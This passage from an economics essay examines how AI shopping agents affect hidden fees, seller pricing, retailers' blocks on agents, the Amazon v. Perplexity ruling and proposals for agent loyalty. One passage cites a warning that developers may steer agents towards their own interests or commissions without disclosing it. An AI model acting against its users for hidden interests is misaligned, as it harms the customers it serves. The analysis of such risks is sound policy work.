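The last result, a burden of $0.38, has a margin of error of $0.94, so the thirty markets show no clear burden on people without assistants. But this result depends heavily on the number of markets. In the ten markets that Huang and Xiao had planned from the start, the burden was $1.71, give or take $1.61, a range that just excludes zero. The next twenty showed a small saving, and combining all thirty gave the $0.38. The researchers had announced the extra runs and the pooling in advance, so they weren't choosing the convenient answer.

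Across the seven versions of the market that Huang and Xiao compared, people without assistants tended to lose where sellers relied heavily on fees and to gain where fees were already low. In one variation, they told sellers that a pricing tool would set the fees. The share of the time in which a seller charged no fees rose from 19% to 89%. Over the whole run, the assistants' users then saved $5.10 a day compared with having no assistant, down from $10.40, because part of the earlier saving had come from avoiding fees.

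### How far the simulation applies to people

The simulated renters read contracts hundreds of times more often than real shoppers do. Huang and Xiao had planned to reject any language model that read this heavily, but both model families they tried failed that check, so they continued with what they call "readers who under-execute". The heavy reading probably makes the simulated sellers more honest than real ones, because a seller gains little by hiding a fee from people who read the terms. On average, 5.6 of the six sellers earned a transparency badge, which required them to list both charges and let renters cancel without obstruction.

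When the researchers replaced the renters with simple programs that didn't read, the sellers obstructed cancellation at half of the shops. People without assistants paid an estimated $5.60 a day more, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Still, real renters are closer to these programs in how little they read, so the $0.38 shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

The most worrying detail is phone-only cancellation, which cut the rate of timely cancellation with an assistant to 13%. Sellers in the main simulation seldom used it, possibly because they would have lost the badge, which was worth about $6.50 to an unassisted renter. Most real sellers have no badge to lose. An agent that can make phone calls might do better than 13%, though the seller could still keep it on hold.

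Other results may not transfer either. Prices were still moving by about $2 a period when the simulation ended, so the market hadn't settled. The $3.70 from missed bookings depends on how often a language model forgets to book a car, and people may forget less often.

### What sellers did when regulators restricted fees

The United States restricted credit card fees in 2010 under the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act. The Act led to lower late fees, and banks could no longer charge customers for exceeding their credit limit unless the customers had agreed to such fees. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues studied 160 million accounts at the eight largest banks. They compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the Act didn't cover and which had followed similar trends before the Act.

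Fees fell by an average of $22.58 per account a year, and by $57.69 for customers with weak credit scores. Banks had warned that they would have to raise other prices, but Agarwal and colleagues' best estimate is that banks recovered none of the lost fees through higher interest charges. They could rule out only a recovery of more than 61%. They also cite a study that found banks recovered about 30% of the revenue they lost to a cap on the fees shops pay for debit card transactions.

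Huang and Xiao use a recovery of 66% as a benchmark for their simulation, treating it as what happened after the credit card rules. But 66% is outside the range consistent with Agarwal and colleagues' data, so the real case is more encouraging than the benchmark suggests.

The Act's effects may not predict how sellers will respond to agents, though. According to Agarwal and colleagues, sellers recover lost fees in full through other charges if competition is perfect or if customers notice every price. Limits on fees can save customers money only when competition is weak and people overlook some charges. Agents make charges easier to notice, so sellers that lose one charge would have more reason to raise another. The Act also protected all cardholders at once, so its effects aren't evidence of what happens when half of customers avoid a fee and the other half keep paying.

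Another part of the Act suggests that agents that only give advice may have little effect. It required card statements to show the monthly payment that would clear the debt in 36 months, but the share of customers paying about that amount rose by only 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this disclosure saved at most $57 million a year in interest, while the limits on fees saved $11.9 billion. Simulated renters nearly always followed their assistant's advice, but real customers may not, so they may need an agent that acts for them.

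Newer rules on all-in pricing require sellers to include compulsory fees in the advertised total. Huang and Xiao cite two 2026 studies, one by Yang on a California law and one by Jin, Wagman and Xing on short-term rentals, as evidence that such rules shift fee revenue rather than eliminate it. A host who can't add a $60 cleaning fee at checkout could raise the nightly price instead. Customers still benefit because they can compare the new price with other hosts' prices.

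Sellers may also change the product. In August 2015, the ticket site StubHub began hiding its fee of about 15% until checkout for half of its American visitors. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) found in *Price Salience and Product Choice* that these visitors bought more tickets and chose more expensive ones, and that the choice of more expensive tickets accounted for at least 28% of the extra revenue. StubHub then hid the fee until checkout across the whole site, and sellers responded by listing better seats and using more round-number prices. If agents make full prices visible again, sellers might list fewer of the best seats. Only people who wanted those seats at the full price would lose out.

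### When better search helps buyers

Cheaper search and more thorough search can have different effects on prices. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, modelled buyers who check whether each seller's product suits them before they buy. In the version where sellers set prices, a buyer checks sellers in order of

value × chance that a product which passes the check proves suitable − price − cost of a check / chance of passing.

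Suppose a suitable caterer is worth £100 to a customer. One caterer charges £60, has a 50% chance of passing a £1 check, and is 90% likely to be suitable if it passes. Its score is £90 − £60 − £2 = £28. An agent that can do the same check for 10p raises the score to £29.80 and makes it worth checking some caterers that weren't worth checking before.

Lucier and colleagues proved that making sellers easier to check leaves buyers at least as well off, even after sellers adjust their prices. The proof covers only the case where all the sellers that buyers still consider are equally good and equally likely to suit them.

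More informative checks can make buyers worse off. Suppose five caterers each pass a basic check 90% of the time. When one passes, at least one rival almost always does too, so it has to keep its price low. If each caterer passes a thorough check of dietary needs and dates only 30% of the time, one that passes has no suitable rival in 24% of cases (0.7⁴) and can charge more. The customer avoids an unsuitable caterer but may pay more for the right one. In the model, the higher price can outweigh the benefit of a better match, but the model doesn't establish how often this happens.

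The encouraging result seems more relevant to hidden terms. Adding up a broadband contract's fees mostly makes a familiar comparison easier. The danger is greater for products like travel insurance, where an agent that checks a customer's medical history against every exclusion may find only one policy that fits.

An agent's mistakes matter too, because sellers can design offers around them. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Jiaqu Ning (2026) tested language models as buyers in a simulated market with two sellers. Each seller disclosed all its charges but could choose its mark-up and whether to state the charges in a simple or complicated way. A buyer with a calculator picked the best offer 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a buyer that received verified totals. Ning then worked out which combinations of prices and wording were stable, meaning that neither seller could gain by changing its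 own. In the stable combination that was worst for customers, the buyer with verified totals did better by about 20 units of the simulation's currency, despite being less accurate.

This can happen if the accurate buyer makes its few mistakes on offers with large mark-ups, since sellers then have a reason to make more of those offers. The size of the difference is very uncertain. When Ning repeated the calculation on resampled scenarios, the difference ranged from 13 units in favour of the calculator to 34 in favour of the totals. The result is better read as a reason to test how an agent's errors affect sellers than as advice to stop using the calculator.

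### Sellers that keep agents out

A seller that can't hide a charge from agents may try to block them from its shop. International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside agents, including Muse, while Walmart allows approved ones within limits that the customer sets. KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026) reports that the kitchenware retailer Williams Sonoma bans outside agents but keeps its own, called Olive. Olive may be good at finding products in the store, but Williams Sonoma has no obvious reason to have it mention cheaper ones elsewhere.

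Blocks on customer accounts could do more harm than blocks on shop pages, because an agent needs the account to check bills and cancel contracts. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, 2026) summarises a report by The Verge that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab now keep agents out of customer accounts. American Express has told customers that agents signing in with their credentials may no longer be able to connect, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). An agent that chose a card for its introductory rate might then be unable to check when that rate ends.

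A seller that blocks agents may have nothing to hide. Banks cite security, which is a serious concern when software holds a customer's password. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, adds that some websites mistake agents for scrapers, programs that copy a site's content in bulk. Money can also be the reason, as with Yelp, which reportedly admits only agents that pay for its data. Sellers that block agents lose any customers who would have bought through one, so sellers with good offers have a reason to let agents in.

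Obstructing cancellation doesn't have that drawback. A seller can let an agent sign up online and then require it to phone to cancel. The British subscription rules due in January should prevent this for newspapers and streaming services, but not for broadband or energy.

### The legal case for protecting agents

Amazon won an injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, after Perplexity had declined to make its shopping agent identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it (Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction in August because Amazon was unlikely to win under federal anti-hacking law. That law applies to whoever "accessed" Amazon's computers, and the court concluded that this was the customer, using the agent as a tool (*Amazon v. Perplexity*, 2026). In September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again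 Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The decision gives agents only limited help, because it is a preliminary ruling on particular facts and doesn't require Amazon to let any agent in. In *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, The Fashion Law expects companies to rely more on their terms of service instead. A shop could, for instance, close the account of a customer who breaks those terms by using an agent.

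In *Consumer Agents*, the law professor Rory Van Loo (2026) argues that the law should actively protect shopping agents. Depression-era American lawmakers gave unions access to workers and put duties on investment advisers, but they wrote consumer law to cover only the relationship between buyer and seller. Van Loo thinks regulators can't ban every trick that raises what people pay, because there are too many and trying would mean supervising most of the economy. An agent that compares final prices could deal with many of them at once.

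Van Loo proposes two steps. The first is to give access by removing the legal and technical barriers that sellers put up. A 2018 California law already does some of this by letting customers obtain their data in a form that software can read and pass on to others. The second is to require loyalty, possibly through a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to put the customer's interests first.

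The second step, requiring agents to be loyal to their users, is hard to postpone. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that developers may steer agents towards their own interests, and that no rule requires them to disclose such conflicts. If the law forced shops to admit every agent before it required loyalty, agents that take commissions would gain access to customers' accounts. A right of access also raises security problems. It would probably have to let a bank insist on a separate login for agents, with limited powers, while preventing the bank from using security as an excuse to block comparison.

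### Designing an agent for terms that change

Developers should assume that sellers will learn an agent's ranking rule and adjust their terms to it, as the shops on Pricewatch did with their shipping charges.

Sellers can easily exploit an agent that compares every offer over the same period. If an agent always compares broadband over 12 months, a seller can charge £24 a month for the first year and £44 after that. The agent will calculate that this is £48 cheaper than a flat £28 a month, but over 18 months it costs £48 more. If the agent instead uses the period for which each customer expects to need the service, sellers can't time the increase to follow a single comparison period. Similarly, using each household's own electricity readings prevents sellers from designing usage credits around a single assumed level of usage.

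The agent's list of terms to check will also go out of date. Once agents count set-up fees, a seller might introduce a charge for "network maintenance" that no field covers. The agent can look for such charges by having a language model list every sentence in a contract that mentions an amount, a percentage or a right to change the price. Software then removes the sentences that already support a field, and a person reads the rest. This check is worth repeating when a seller suddenly cuts its headline price.

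Customers' bills provide a second check. If one company's bills are typically £4 a month higher than the agent predicted, and other companies' bills aren't, the agent has probably missed a charge. It can add the £4 to that company's offers until somebody identifies the charge.

An offer's total cost should also include the risk that the seller obstructs cancellation. In the earlier example, an offer that rises from £20 to £45 saves £96 if the agent switches on time, but costs £145 extra if the agent fails and the customer then has a 5% chance of leaving each month. With a 97% success rate, the expected saving is about £89. With the 13% success rate that Huang and Xiao measured for phone-only cancellation, the expected loss is about £114. The cancellation method therefore changes this customer's expected cost by roughly £200, far more than most differences in headline price.

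Agents should be careful about what they tell sellers. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) points out that a seller can set a personal price if it can estimate how much a customer is willing to pay. An agent that opens a negotiation with "my customer can afford up to £40 a month" is unlikely to be offered £28. The agent can instead ask for the seller's best price without revealing the limit.

Before releasing a new ranking rule, the developer can test it against both a fixed set of offers and simulated sellers that change their terms to earn more. The score should be what customers pay after the sellers have had many rounds to adapt. The test should also include customers without agents, to show whether the savings come at their expense. Any trick that works for the simulated sellers can become a new trap pair in the fixed test.
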